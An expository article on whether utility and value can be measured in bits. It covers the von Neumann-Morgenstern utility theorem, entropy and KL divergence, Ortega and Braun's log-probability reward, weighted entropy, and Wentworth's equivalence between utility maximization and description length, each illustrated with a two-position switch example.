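# Measuring Utility and Value in Bits

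## What utility scales and bits each measure

Measuring value in bits means using the standard unit of information theory to state what an agent wants, or how well it gets what it wants. Information theory measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, and one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's values by giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Several proposals express values in bits, some of them from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are.

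Utility has no fixed unit, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand leaves its choices unchanged, and a utility of five could just as well be 5,000. Multiplying a number of bits by a thousand does change the quantity measured, from a postcard's worth of text to a book's. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which represents five bits whoever sends it. It is therefore not obvious what "five bits of utility" could mean.

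### The utility scale

The modern utility scale rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
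- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, it likes C at least as well as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as well as A, it also likes a chance p of B at least as well as the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

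An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o and p(o) is the chance of o in the lottery L. The function is not unique. If u does the job, so does every u′ = a·u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Mathematicians call such a change a positive affine transformation.

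*Preferences and Utility*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the utility of an outcome as the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Setting Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1 makes Bangkok's utility 3/4, while setting them to 1 and 5 makes it 4. Each utility u on the first scale becomes 4u + 1 on the second, and both scales represent the same preferences.

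Cardiff has 4/3 of Bangkok's utility on the original scale and 5/4 on the new one. The difference between the two cities also changes, from 1/4 to 1. The ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, because subtracting one utility from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. Since levels and differences depend on the scale, there is no invariant way to state how much utility an agent scored over its life, as Arbital's *Utility function* points out.

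Those ratios are also the only information about utility needed to make a choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. The step from carrying the umbrella to having free hands was as large as the step from getting wet to carrying the umbrella, and it is now twice as large. With a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home becomes the better choice when that ratio exceeds 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

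Utilities on the 0-to-1 scale are probabilities, so they can be converted to bits by taking minus the base-2 logarithm, which gives 0.415 bits for Bangkok's 3/4. But taking a logarithm is not an affine transformation, so it does not preserve the traveller's preferences over lotteries. If log₂ u were the traveller's utility function, Amsterdam would have a utility of minus infinity, and so would any lottery with even the smallest chance of Amsterdam. The traveller would then no longer accept the 3/4 lottery as a fair swap for Bangkok.

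The theorem also relies on an agent's preferences over every mixture of every lottery, and a few observed choices determine its utilities much less precisely. In Arbital's example, an agent has utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. It prefers a 70% chance of chocolate to a sure vanilla, and a sure vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate. With the other two utilities fixed, any value for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10 would produce the same two choices.

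Some preferences have no utility function. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Maurice Allais introduced puzzles of this kind in the early 1950s. The first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no u fits both. In agent foundations, the notes *Values* treat the utility function as the canonical way to represent values, but as an idealization that most real agents will not match. An agent without a utility function has no utilities to convert into bits.

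### What a bit measures

A measurement in bits depends only on probabilities. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Scarlett (2022), in *Information Measures*, sets aside importance, which he considers usually too subjective to quantify. Most of the difficulties with proposals to measure value in bits arise because bits leave out meaning and importance.

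The information content of an event x, also known as its surprise, is

I(x) = −log₂ p(x).

Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries one bit. If a bent coin lands heads three times in four, heads carries only 0.415 bits and tails carries 2. *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Trîmbiţaş, 2012) notes that many other formulas would also make rare events more informative. The logarithm's advantage is that it turns products into sums. Two heads in independent fair tosses have a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and carry 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Shannon used the same intuition when he wrote that two punched cards should have twice the storage capacity of one.

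The zero and unit of a utility scale are both arbitrary, but for information only the unit is. The base of the logarithm sets the unit: base 2 gives bits, and base e gives natural units, or nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits. The zero is fixed because an event that was certain to happen carries no information in any unit.

Entropy is the average information content of a distribution's outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

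The fair coin has an entropy of one bit and the bent coin 0.811 bits. Entropy is also a measure of code length. A code gives each outcome a string of binary digits, and a good code gives frequent outcomes short strings, as Morse code gives E a single dot. The ideal string for an outcome of probability q has −log₂ q digits, so entropy is the lowest average length per outcome that any code can approach over a long run.

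A code can also fit the wrong distribution. Suppose that outcomes follow p while someone built the code for q. The average length is then the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

and the excess over H(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

Encoding tosses of a fair coin with a code for the bent one gives a cross-entropy of 1.2075 bits per toss, where one bit would be enough. The divergence is the excess, 0.2075 bits, a figure worked out in *Elements of Information Theory* (2006). Encoding the bent coin with a code for the fair one takes one bit per toss where 0.8113 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.1887 bits. The two values differ, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, is zero only when p and q are the same, and is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows.

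Mutual information is how much observing one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that X still has once Y is known. Suppose that a friend reports the fall of a fair coin and is right three times in four. Before the report the entropy is one bit. After it, the odds are 3 to 1 and 0.811 bits remain, so the report has supplied 0.189 bits. The divergence of the bent coin from the fair one had the same value, and this is no coincidence: mutual information is the average KL divergence between what the observer believes after the observation and before it. "On average" matters here. *Elements of Information Theory* has a variable with an entropy of 0.544 bits and an observation that settles it completely three times in four. The remaining time the observation leaves the odds even, at a full bit, and the observer is less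 certain than before. The average still falls, to 0.25 bits.

### The switch example

A switch with two positions, A and B, is enough to compare the proposals. If the agent does nothing or follows its default, each position has probability one half. This is the baseline distribution. The agent values A at 1 and B at 0, and when it acts, it gets A 90% of the time.

The agent's expected utility is 0.9, against 0.5 at baseline. Multiplying its utilities by a thousand changes these figures to 900 and 500 but doesn't change anything the agent does. When the agent acts, the position of the switch has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the KL divergence of the agent's results from the baseline is 0.531 bits. The multiplication changes neither of these information-theoretic figures. But they would also be the same if the agent wanted B and was bad at working the switch, so nobody could tell from the 0.531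 bits alone whether things went well for it.

To convert utility into bits, a proposal has to supply a zero point and a conversion rate, since preferences determine neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a privileged option with zero utility would give meaning to ratios of distances from it, and the baseline is an obvious candidate. The conversion rate is harder to find. The agent's preferences don't determine whether the step from B to A is one bit or a thousand, and a proposal that derives code lengths from utilities will give different lengths if someone rescales the utilities first.

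### Six quantities in bits

Not every proposal is trying to make that conversion, because the proposals do not all measure the same thing. With the switch alone, at least six quantities could come in bits:

- How desirable an outcome is. Position A gets one number and B another, and the agent's preferences decide which is larger.
- How hard the outcome was to reach. The count depends on how rarely the baseline does at least as well, and the agent's preferences enter only through their order.
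- What deciding costs. To get from 50% to 90% the agent has to process information, and the bits are an expense to weigh against the utility it gains.
- What information earns. If the agent bets on the position of the switch round after round, a tip about it raises the rate at which its money can grow. That rate, too, comes in bits per round.
- How much information the agent gains. A curious agent may care nothing for A or B as such and want only to find out where the switch stands. At baseline, one look gives it one bit.
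- How long the value system is to state. "A is worth 1 and B is worth 0" takes some number of binary digits to write down, and the number is the same whether or not the agent ever gets A.

Outside the switch example, an outcome's value need not match how unlikely it is. Making 100 fair coins land in an order written down beforehand is a 100-bit feat, but it may be worth nothing to anybody. A glass of water may save a life, and in most places getting one takes no unusual luck or skill. A proposal that is sound for one of the six quantities can therefore be useless for another, and two figures may not be comparable even if both are in bits.

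Measuring value in bits has four claimed advantages. First, bits would provide a common unit, which utility lacks, so values from different problems (and perhaps from different agents) could be compared. Second, the information in independent events adds up, so the value of independent achievements might also add up if it were measured in bits. Third, beliefs and goals would share a unit, since an agent's uncertainty about the world is already measured in bits. Fourth, information theory supplies upper limits that hold for any agent, however capable. A variable with n possible outcomes has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for the position of the switch. No observation can yield more information about the variable than its entropy, and by the data-processing inequality, processing the observation afterwards cannot add any.

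## Reward defined as the logarithm of probability

One way to measure value in units of information is to define it as a quantity of information. *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) defines the reward of an event as the logarithm of its probability. The reward is then just below zero for a likely event and far below zero for an unlikely one. The paper appeared in 2010 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence.

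Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, justify the definition with what they call a teleological interpretation of probability, one that explains what happens by a purpose. An observer watching a system with no explicit reward signal might say that some of its possible histories are more probable than others because the system finds them more desirable. A designer reasons in the other direction and builds an agent so that the histories it desires become probable.

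### Why the requirements force a logarithm

Ortega and Braun place three requirements on rewards. Here r(x|y) is the reward of event x once y has happened.

- Real-valued: every reward is a real number.
- Additive: r(x, y|z) = r(x|z) + r(y|x, z). The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the second comes after the first.
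- Consistent: x given u has a higher reward than y given v exactly when it is more probable.

Under the consistency requirement, neither of two equally probable events can have a higher reward than the other, so their rewards are equal. An event's reward therefore depends only on its probability p and can be written g(p).

If each of n events has probability p given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all of them happen is pⁿ. By additivity, their joint reward is n times the reward of one, so g(pⁿ) = n·g(p). Setting p to 1 shows that an event that is certain has a reward of zero. By consistency, any less probable event has a negative reward.

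It remains to compare two probabilities p and q, both below 1. For any n there is a whole number m such that

q^(m+1) < pⁿ ≤ q^m,

and because rewards come in the same order as probabilities,

(m+1)·g(q) < n·g(p) ≤ m·g(q).

Taking logarithms in the first line and dividing by n·log q, which is negative, puts log p / log q between m/n and (m+1)/n. Dividing the second line by n·g(q), also negative, puts g(p)/g(q) in the same interval. The interval is 1/n wide and n can be as large as one likes, so the two ratios are equal. With q held fixed, this means that

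r(x|y) = k log P(x|y)

for some positive constant k. Ortega and Braun took this last step from Shannon's derivation of entropy. (Their printed proof has the bounds on pⁿ the wrong way round, which does not affect the result.)

For example, 0.9¹⁰⁰ lies between 0.5¹⁶ and 0.5¹⁵, so the reward of a 90% event must be between 0.15 and 0.16 times the reward of a fair coin landing heads. Using an exponent of 1,000 instead of 100 for 0.9 narrows the bounds to 0.152 and 0.153.

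The constant k only sets the unit, and Ortega and Braun set it to 1 and work in nats. The reward of an event is then the negative of its information content, so a surprising event counts as a loss. Their formula also applies to the switch example, which they do not discuss. If the system's own probabilities are 0.9 for position A and 0.1 for B, the reward is −0.152 bits for A and −3.322 bits for B. The expected reward is −0.469 bits, the negative of the position's entropy.

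Defining reward as the logarithm of probability gives "five bits of utility" a definite meaning. An event with five bits more reward than another is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. A is nine times as probable as B, so its reward is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.170 bits higher.

An impossible event has a reward of minus infinity, so the first requirement holds only for events that can happen. The proof also needs a large supply of events, because for a two-position switch considered alone, rewards of −1 and −2, or any other negative numbers in the right order, satisfy all three requirements. Ortega and Braun's first paper assumes a rich enough set of events, while their July 2010 paper instead requires a single rule that works for every probability distribution.

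### From a scale of desirability to rewards

Rewards that never rise above zero look odd as a scale of value. Ortega and Braun answer this with a second theorem, which starts from any numbers d(ω) that state how desirable each outcome ω is. For every positive constant α, the rewards

r(ω) = α·d(ω) + β, where β = −ln Σ e^(α·d(ω′)),

are the logarithms of a proper probability distribution,

P(ω) = e^(α·d(ω)) / Σ e^(α·d(ω′)).

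This is the softmax distribution, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility. Physicists know it as the Gibbs distribution, with temperature 1/α. The inverse temperature α is the number of nats per unit of utility, and β makes the probabilities add up to one. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum of the exponentials must also be finite, a condition that Ortega and Braun leave out. Infinitely many equally desirable outcomes would violate it.

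The change from d to r is a positive affine transformation, so if d is an agent's utility function, r represents the same preferences over lotteries, unlike the logarithm of a 0-to-1 utility. But the theorem holds for every positive α, so it does not determine the conversion rate from utility to bits. If d is 1 for A and 0 for B, an α of 1 gives A a probability of 0.731 and puts the two positions 1.443 bits apart, while an α of 2.197 gives the familiar 0.9 and 3.170 bits. Both versions of r represent the same preferences. Finding the right α requires observing how often the agent chooses A, and the resulting number of bits measures how consistently the agent chooses as much as how strongly it prefers A.

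The level of a reward has a different weakness, since β depends on every outcome in the list. Suppose the switch gains a third position, C, that is exactly as desirable as A, while α stays the same. The probability of A falls from 9/10 to 9/19 and its reward falls from −0.152 to −1.078 bits, although the agent likes A as much as before. The difference between the rewards of A and B is still 3.170 bits. In the July 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun allow an arbitrary constant in every utility because they hold that only differences in utility are meaningful.

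### Reward per time step

A long history is improbable whatever happens in it, so the total reward of most histories falls without limit as they grow. Ortega and Braun therefore define the utility of a history as its average reward per time step:

U(x₁ … xₜ) = (1/t) Σ r(x_τ | x₁ … x_{τ−1}).

If the switch is at A nine times in ten steps and at B once, the rewards add up to −4.690 bits, and the utility of the history is −0.469 bits per step. The expected utility of any process is minus its entropy per step. "Utility" here is a property of a whole history, and the probabilities of the process that produces the history determine it completely.

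An agent seldom controls everything that happens to it, so Ortega and Braun extend the definition to two systems that take turns. The agent produces actions and the environment produces observations. Each system has probabilities for both actions and observations. Actions follow the agent's probabilities, P, and observations follow the environment's probabilities, Q. The probabilities that P gives to observations and Q gives to actions are predictions.

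The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that P gives to the whole exchange. That logarithm splits into a part for the actions and a part for the observations. Averaging both over what actually happens gives

E[r_P] = −H(actions) − H(observations) − D(Q‖P),

where the KL divergence compares the actual probabilities of the observations with the predicted ones. The agent loses reward through the randomness of its own actions, through the randomness of the environment and through bad predictions. The environment's expected reward has the same two entropies, but its divergence measures how badly it predicts the agent's actions.

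Ortega and Braun conclude that an agent must recognize the structure of its environment to exploit it. A designer can directly reduce the randomness of the agent's actions and its prediction errors, but can influence the randomness of the environment only indirectly. The terms also affect one another, so in some games a random policy can increase the total reward because the smaller divergence more than offsets the extra entropy.

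### A coin and a game of pennies

In the first of two simulations, a learner predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After n heads in t tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2) and predicts the side it considers more likely. Its predictions follow a fixed rule, so they add no entropy. In Ortega and Braun's plots of the first 100 tosses, the divergence falls towards zero and the learner's reward levels off at minus the entropy of the coin.

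The paper doesn't state that value, but the coin's entropy makes it −0.325 nats per toss, or −0.469 bits. The paper's formula also gives the expected reward before the learner reaches that value. Before the first toss, the learner considers both sides equally likely and its expected reward is −0.693 nats, with 0.368 nats of the loss due to its bad prediction. After nine heads in ten tosses, it expects heads with probability 10/12, and its expected reward has risen to −0.343 nats.

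The coin also has an expected reward. In Ortega and Braun's model, the coin assigns equal probability to the learner calling heads or tails, so once the learner calls heads every time, the coin's expected reward stays at −1.018 nats per toss.

The learner's reward does not depend on whether its calls are right. If it learned the coin's bias and then called tails every time, it would be wrong on 90% of tosses. Its reward would still settle at −0.325 nats, because its calls would have no entropy and its predictions would be accurate.

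In the second simulation, two learners play matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails; Player 1 wins if the sides match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. Both players count the opponent's past plays and tend to choose the side that would win against those plays, with some randomness. Over 500 rounds, both approach an even mix of heads and tails, the game's equilibrium, and learn to predict each other's frequencies. Each player's actions then have an entropy of ln 2 nats, so each player's expected reward is −1.386 nats per round, or −2 bits.

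This figure doesn't take winning into account either. If both players showed heads in every round and both expected it, each would have a reward of zero, the maximum, even though player 2 would lose every round.

### Wanting what rarely happens

An agent that can get what it wants will make those outcomes probable, but an outcome can be probable without the agent wanting it. Suppose the switch is stiff, so an agent that values A at 1 and B at 0 gets A only 10% of the time. The formula then assigns −3.322 bits to A and −0.152 bits to B, which reverses the agent's preferences.

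In his doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) accepts one such case, in which losing the lottery is far more probable than winning it, though winning is better. He limits the consistency requirement to "free" systems, which choose the probabilities of their own events. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) likewise assume a decision-maker who can choose any probabilities, and they reverse the ordering for an adversary. They use the conversion to develop a theory of the resources that decisions require.

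The restriction removes the lottery, but also much of what the first paper covers. The learner does not choose how the coin falls, yet its probabilities for the coin count towards its reward just as those for its own calls do. In standard decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a utility function represents an agent's desires and a separate probability function represents its beliefs. Somebody who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine considers rain more likely, but may still hope for sunshine. A single function for both desires and beliefs cannot describe this person.

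Using one function for both has a further consequence when the agent learns. Let the environment set the switch, and let it choose A 10% of the time. An agent that wants A could put its desire into its probabilities through the softmax, with 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Its expected reward is then −3.005 bits per step. If it adopts the true frequencies instead, its expected reward rises to −0.469 bits. A comes no more often than before. The agent has gained 2.536 bits per step by no longer expecting A, which in this framework is the same as no longer wanting it. (Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, also writes preferences as probabilities of observations.)

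Even for a free system, this reward only partly matches ordinary utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility and can choose either position will always choose A, even if it prefers A only slightly. B then has probability zero, so the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The logarithms of an agent's probabilities show how strong its preferences are only if it chooses with some randomness.

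### The inert process

A process that can take only one course has zero entropy, so its expected utility is zero, the highest possible value. A stone that is certain to stay in place therefore reaches the maximum, as does a switch jammed at B. A working agent that sets the switch to A 90% of the time scores lower, at −0.469 bits per step.

Ortega and Braun need to compare utilities from different reward functions, which weakens the objection that the stone and the agent can't be compared because their utilities have no common unit. They advise designers to increase an agent's performance by making its actions less random and its predictions more accurate. Following this advice means comparing agents with different probabilities, and hence different reward functions. By that standard, the best design would be an agent that always does the same thing in an environment where nothing unexpected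 happens.

Ortega notes in his thesis that every event an agent observes either lowers its utility or leaves it unchanged, which he admits sounds counterintuitive. He answers that a free system, if it must act, will favour the outcomes that reduce its utility least. This explains how a system chooses among outcomes when it must act, but a system to which nothing further can happen still does at least as well as any that acts. Ortega also warns that his concept of utility does not correspond to the classical one. On that reading, his utilities describe how predictable a system is, and an inert process is the most predictable.

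### The value of "A or B"

The difference from ordinary value is clearest when two events are alternatives. If A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, so Ortega and Braun obtain the rule

2^r(A or B) = 2^r(A) + 2^r(B)

for rewards in bits. "A or B" therefore always has a higher reward than A alone or B alone, provided that both are possible. For the switch the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.1, so the reward of "A or B" is zero, against −0.152 for A and −3.322 for B. By the same rule, "the driver gets home safely or crashes" has a higher reward than "the driver gets home safely".

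The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also attached values to events, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), but he used an average. For alternatives that exclude each other,

des(A or B) = [P(A)·des(A) + P(B)·des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where des stands for desirability. The value of "A or B" lies between the values of A and B, and equals them only if they are the same. With A at 1 and B at 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9. Desirability in Jeffrey's sense can be understood as the value of a piece of news. To learn that the driver either got home or crashed is worse than to learn that she got home, and better than to learn that she crashed.

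The two rules also differ in how they treat added detail. Suppose somebody has coffee on half of all mornings and a croissant with half of those coffees. In Ortega and Braun's terms, coffee has a reward of −1 bit, while coffee with a croissant and coffee without one each have a reward of −2 bits. Adding detail can lower the reward but never raise it, even when the detail is welcome. In Jeffrey's theory, if coffee with a croissant is worth 10 and coffee without one is worth 6, coffee is worth 8, the average of the two, and learning that there is also a croissant raises the value to 10.

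Both theories can give the value zero to an event that is sure to happen, since Jeffrey proposed that news one already has is worth nothing. Zero is the highest possible value in Ortega and Braun's theory, while in Jeffrey's good news is positive and bad news is negative. If his values for the switch are shifted to use that zero, A is worth +0.1 and B is worth −0.9, so the likely good outcome is mildly good news and the unlikely bad one is very bad news. These values are not in bits, and their unit is as arbitrary as that of any other utility. But because desirability is separate from probability, an agent who prefers B can have the same probabilities and the opposite values, −0.1 for A and +0.9 for B.

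## Maximizing utility as shortening a description

Ortega and Braun equated what an agent wants with what it makes probable, so their reward cannot describe an agent that wants one thing and usually gets another. Other proposals define the utility function separately and combine it with probabilities to get a number of bits.

### Weighted entropy

Belis and Guiasu made an early attempt in 1968. They gave each outcome a weight for its usefulness and put the weights into Shannon's formula for entropy:

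H_w(p) = −Σ w(x) · p(x) log₂ p(x).

Shannon's entropy does not depend on what the outcomes are, which *Weighted entropy* (2017) describes as a drawback in many situations. According to Srivastava (2011), weighted entropy was meant to combine information, which is objective and depends on probabilities, with utility, which is subjective. The weights cannot be negative, and if they are all 1, the formula gives ordinary entropy.

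With weights of 1 for A and 0 for B, the weighted entropy of the switch falls from 0.5 bits at baseline to 0.137 bits when the agent acts. But weighted entropy is zero whenever the outcome is certain, so a switch jammed at B scores the same as one that is always at A. The formula measures uncertainty about the outcomes that matter, which can fall even when the agent doesn't get what it wants.

The result also depends on where the utility scale places zero. Suppose a clumsy agent gets A only 30% of the time. Its weighted entropy is 0.521 bits, slightly above the baseline's 0.5. Adding 1 to both utilities changes these figures to 1.402 and 1.5 bits, which reverses their order even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

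The units are also not bits in the usual sense. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) points out that weighted entropy is not the expected amount of information in a sample. Aggarwal and Picard (1978), in *Functional Equations and Information Measures with Preference*, note that it also lacks the branching property of Shannon entropy, which lets one split a choice into stages and add up their entropies, each weighted by how often that stage is reached. For example, a choice among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a Shannon entropy of 1.5 bits. Separating the first outcome from the other two takes one bit, and separating those two takes one more bit half the time. Statisticians still use the weighted formula where some outcomes matter more than others. *Context-sensitive hypothesis-testing and exponential families* (2024) mentions setting priorities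 among industrial processes when resources are limited.

*Disutility as a Probability*, a 1980 note in *Management Science*, showed that ordinary information theory can express the weighted measure if we interpret utilities or disutilities as probabilities. For instance, if a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 is the chance that outcome x matters, then w(x)·p(x) is the chance that x both happens and matters.

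### A code built from utilities

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, also turns utilities into probabilities, but he then uses them to build a code. He starts from the idea that to optimize is to push the world into a small set of states from many different starting points. In his example, which he takes from Alex Flint, a builder starts with a pile of lumber and will still end up with a house if somebody moves the pile ten feet to the left.

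A probabilistic model can assign high probability to there being a house. A good code for this model has short strings for states of the world with a house and long strings for states without one. This makes it a bad code for a building site full of lumber, which is why Wentworth chooses it. As the builder works, the description of the site in this code gets shorter.

The same construction works for any utility function u, at least if the number of outcomes is finite. In base 2, the first step is to form the softmax distribution

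M₂(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x′).

The ideal code for M₂ gives outcome x a string of −log₂ M₂(x) digits, which is log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of utility makes the string one digit shorter. If M₁ is the distribution of what actually happens, the average length of the strings is the cross-entropy

H(M₁, M₂) = log₂ Z − E[u],

where E[u] is the expected utility under M₁. Nothing the agent does can change Z, so the action with the shortest expected description is the action with the highest expected utility. The conversion also works in reverse, because log₂ M₂ is a utility function for any code that somebody might start with.

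For the switch, 2¹ + 2⁰ = 3, so M₂ gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. The code lengths are 0.585 bits for A and 1.585 bits for B. The expected length is 1.085 bits at baseline and falls to 0.9 × 0.585 + 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.685 bits when the agent acts, a gain of 0.4 bits.

A switch jammed at B got the highest score under Ortega and Braun's reward. In Wentworth's code, each outcome of such a switch takes 1.585 bits to describe, the worst possible result, because the probabilities that define the code are separate from the probabilities of what happens. M₁ is how an outside observer would describe events, and M₂ is what the world is moving towards. Wentworth warns that neither is the agent's own picture of the world.

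The preferences alone decide which states have short descriptions, so a short description in this sense need not be a simple one. Sonata Green, a commenter on the post, imagined somebody who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, even though there are more ways to arrange many holes than few. Wentworth answered that the code can give smooth walls even longer strings.

### Less noise or a closer match

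A cross-entropy is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence, so

expected code length = H(M₁) + D(M₁‖M₂).

Wentworth interprets this as two goals, making the world more predictable and making it look like the model M₂. If the entropy cannot change, maximizing utility reduces to making the world resemble M₂ as closely as possible.

For the switch, however, the two terms move in opposite directions. At baseline the entropy is 1 bit and the divergence is 0.085 bits. When the agent acts, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, but the divergence rises to 0.216 because getting A 90% of the time overshoots the model's 2/3. An agent that matched M₂ perfectly would have zero divergence but an expected length of 0.918 bits, which is worse than the 0.685 bits achieved by acting this way. One anonymous commenter objected that an agent with full control would simply choose the best outcome every time, so only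 the entropy term matters. Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent chooses. With full control, the entropy is zero for either outcome, but the divergence is 0.585 bits for A and 1.585 for B.

One can always hold the entropy fixed by adding variables to the description of the world. Suppose the baseline position of the switch depends on a fair coin, while the agent's method gives A unless a ten-sided die shows a ten. If the coin toss and the die roll both happen in every case, and the description includes both results, the entropy is 1 + log₂ 10 = 4.322 bits whichever method sets the switch. If M₂ also treats every coin and die result as equally likely, the divergence falls from 1.085 to 0.685 bits when the agent acts, which accounts for the whole gain of 0.4 bits. How much of an improvement counts as "less noise" therefore depends on what the description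 includes.

### The scaling objection

The gain of 0.4 bits equals the gain in expected utility, 0.9 − 0.5. If the agent's utilities are 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, Z is 1,025 and the code lengths are 0.001 and 10.001 bits. The expected length then falls from 5.001 to 1.001 bits, a gain of 4 bits, even though the agent has the same preferences and gets A just as often.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel make this objection in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). They had hoped to find a measure of optimization with a standard unit, as Shannon had for information. They accept that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, since differences between actions are exactly the same on both scales. But this is because the cross-entropy is just the expected utility with its sign reversed and a constant added, so a "bit" here is a unit of expected utility under another name.

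Like Ortega and Braun's derivation, Wentworth's does not fix the inverse temperature, so his bits would have a definite size only if something other than the utility function determined M₂.

The equivalence can still be useful for translating between utility and description length. Wentworth hoped it would lead to information-theoretic theorems about agents, and perhaps to a connection with thermodynamics. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, offered $5,000 for a proof that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal model of the world and a search process. Nobody had proved this theorem when he made the offer.

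### Unbounded utility

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the equivalence could hold for someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. No string is shorter than zero bits, so every code has a best outcome, but it is always possible to add another paperclip. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips needs a longer description before it is optimized. If the limit is ten paperclips, the unoptimized world might take 100 bits and the perfect one 1 bit. If the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, the unoptimized world might take 10¹⁰¹ bits, and the perfect one still takes 1.

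Wentworth calculated what happens when utility has no upper limit. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 and the number of paperclips x is less than n. In base 2, Z is 2ⁿ − 1, and the string for x paperclips has log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − x digits, or about n − x. The string for nine paperclips is about 1 bit long if n is 10 and about 11 bits long if n is 20. As n grows, the string for any given number of paperclips grows without bound, but the string for three paperclips is always exactly 2 bits shorter than the string for one paperclip.

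Wentworth therefore drops the part that all the strings share and measures lengths from a reference point. This gives an improper distribution, one whose probabilities add up to infinity. He compares the method to the usual treatment of real numbers, which also take infinitely many bits to write down. Comparisons stay consistent, but the "length" for x paperclips is now −x. Since a string can't have negative length, the "lengths" in the unbounded case don't correspond to any code and are just the utility function with a minus sign.

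### The easily pleased agent and the heavy rocks

A commenter called localdeity doubted that compression has much to do with utility. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and an agent hates a randomly chosen quarter of the states and likes the rest. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, so the agent can get everything it wants by shortening the description by 0.42 bits, no matter how strongly it prefers the liked states.

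Wentworth called this a feature of the approach. Such an agent has a very large target to hit, and other agents give up little by letting it have its way. He added that compression, unlike an arbitrary utility scale, gives meaning to "large" and "small" changes.

However, the 0.42 bits are the logarithm of 4/3, which depends only on the share of states that the agent likes, and they do not come from Wentworth's formula. In his code, with utilities of 1 and 0, moving from a random state to a liked one saves 0.25 bits on average, because expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1. With utilities of 1,000 and 0, the same move saves 250 bits on average, although 100 bits are enough to specify any state of this world. His reply is a good defence of counting how rare the liked states are, but his formula measures something different, so the reply does not answer the scaling objection.

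In another of localdeity's examples, a wall has ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and there are ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each person wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits of compression, but filling the top row takes far more work. Similarly, anyone can type 100 digits of their choice, which is 332 bits, while getting a fortune of exactly a trillion dollars, out of all whole-dollar amounts up to a trillion, is only 40 bits.

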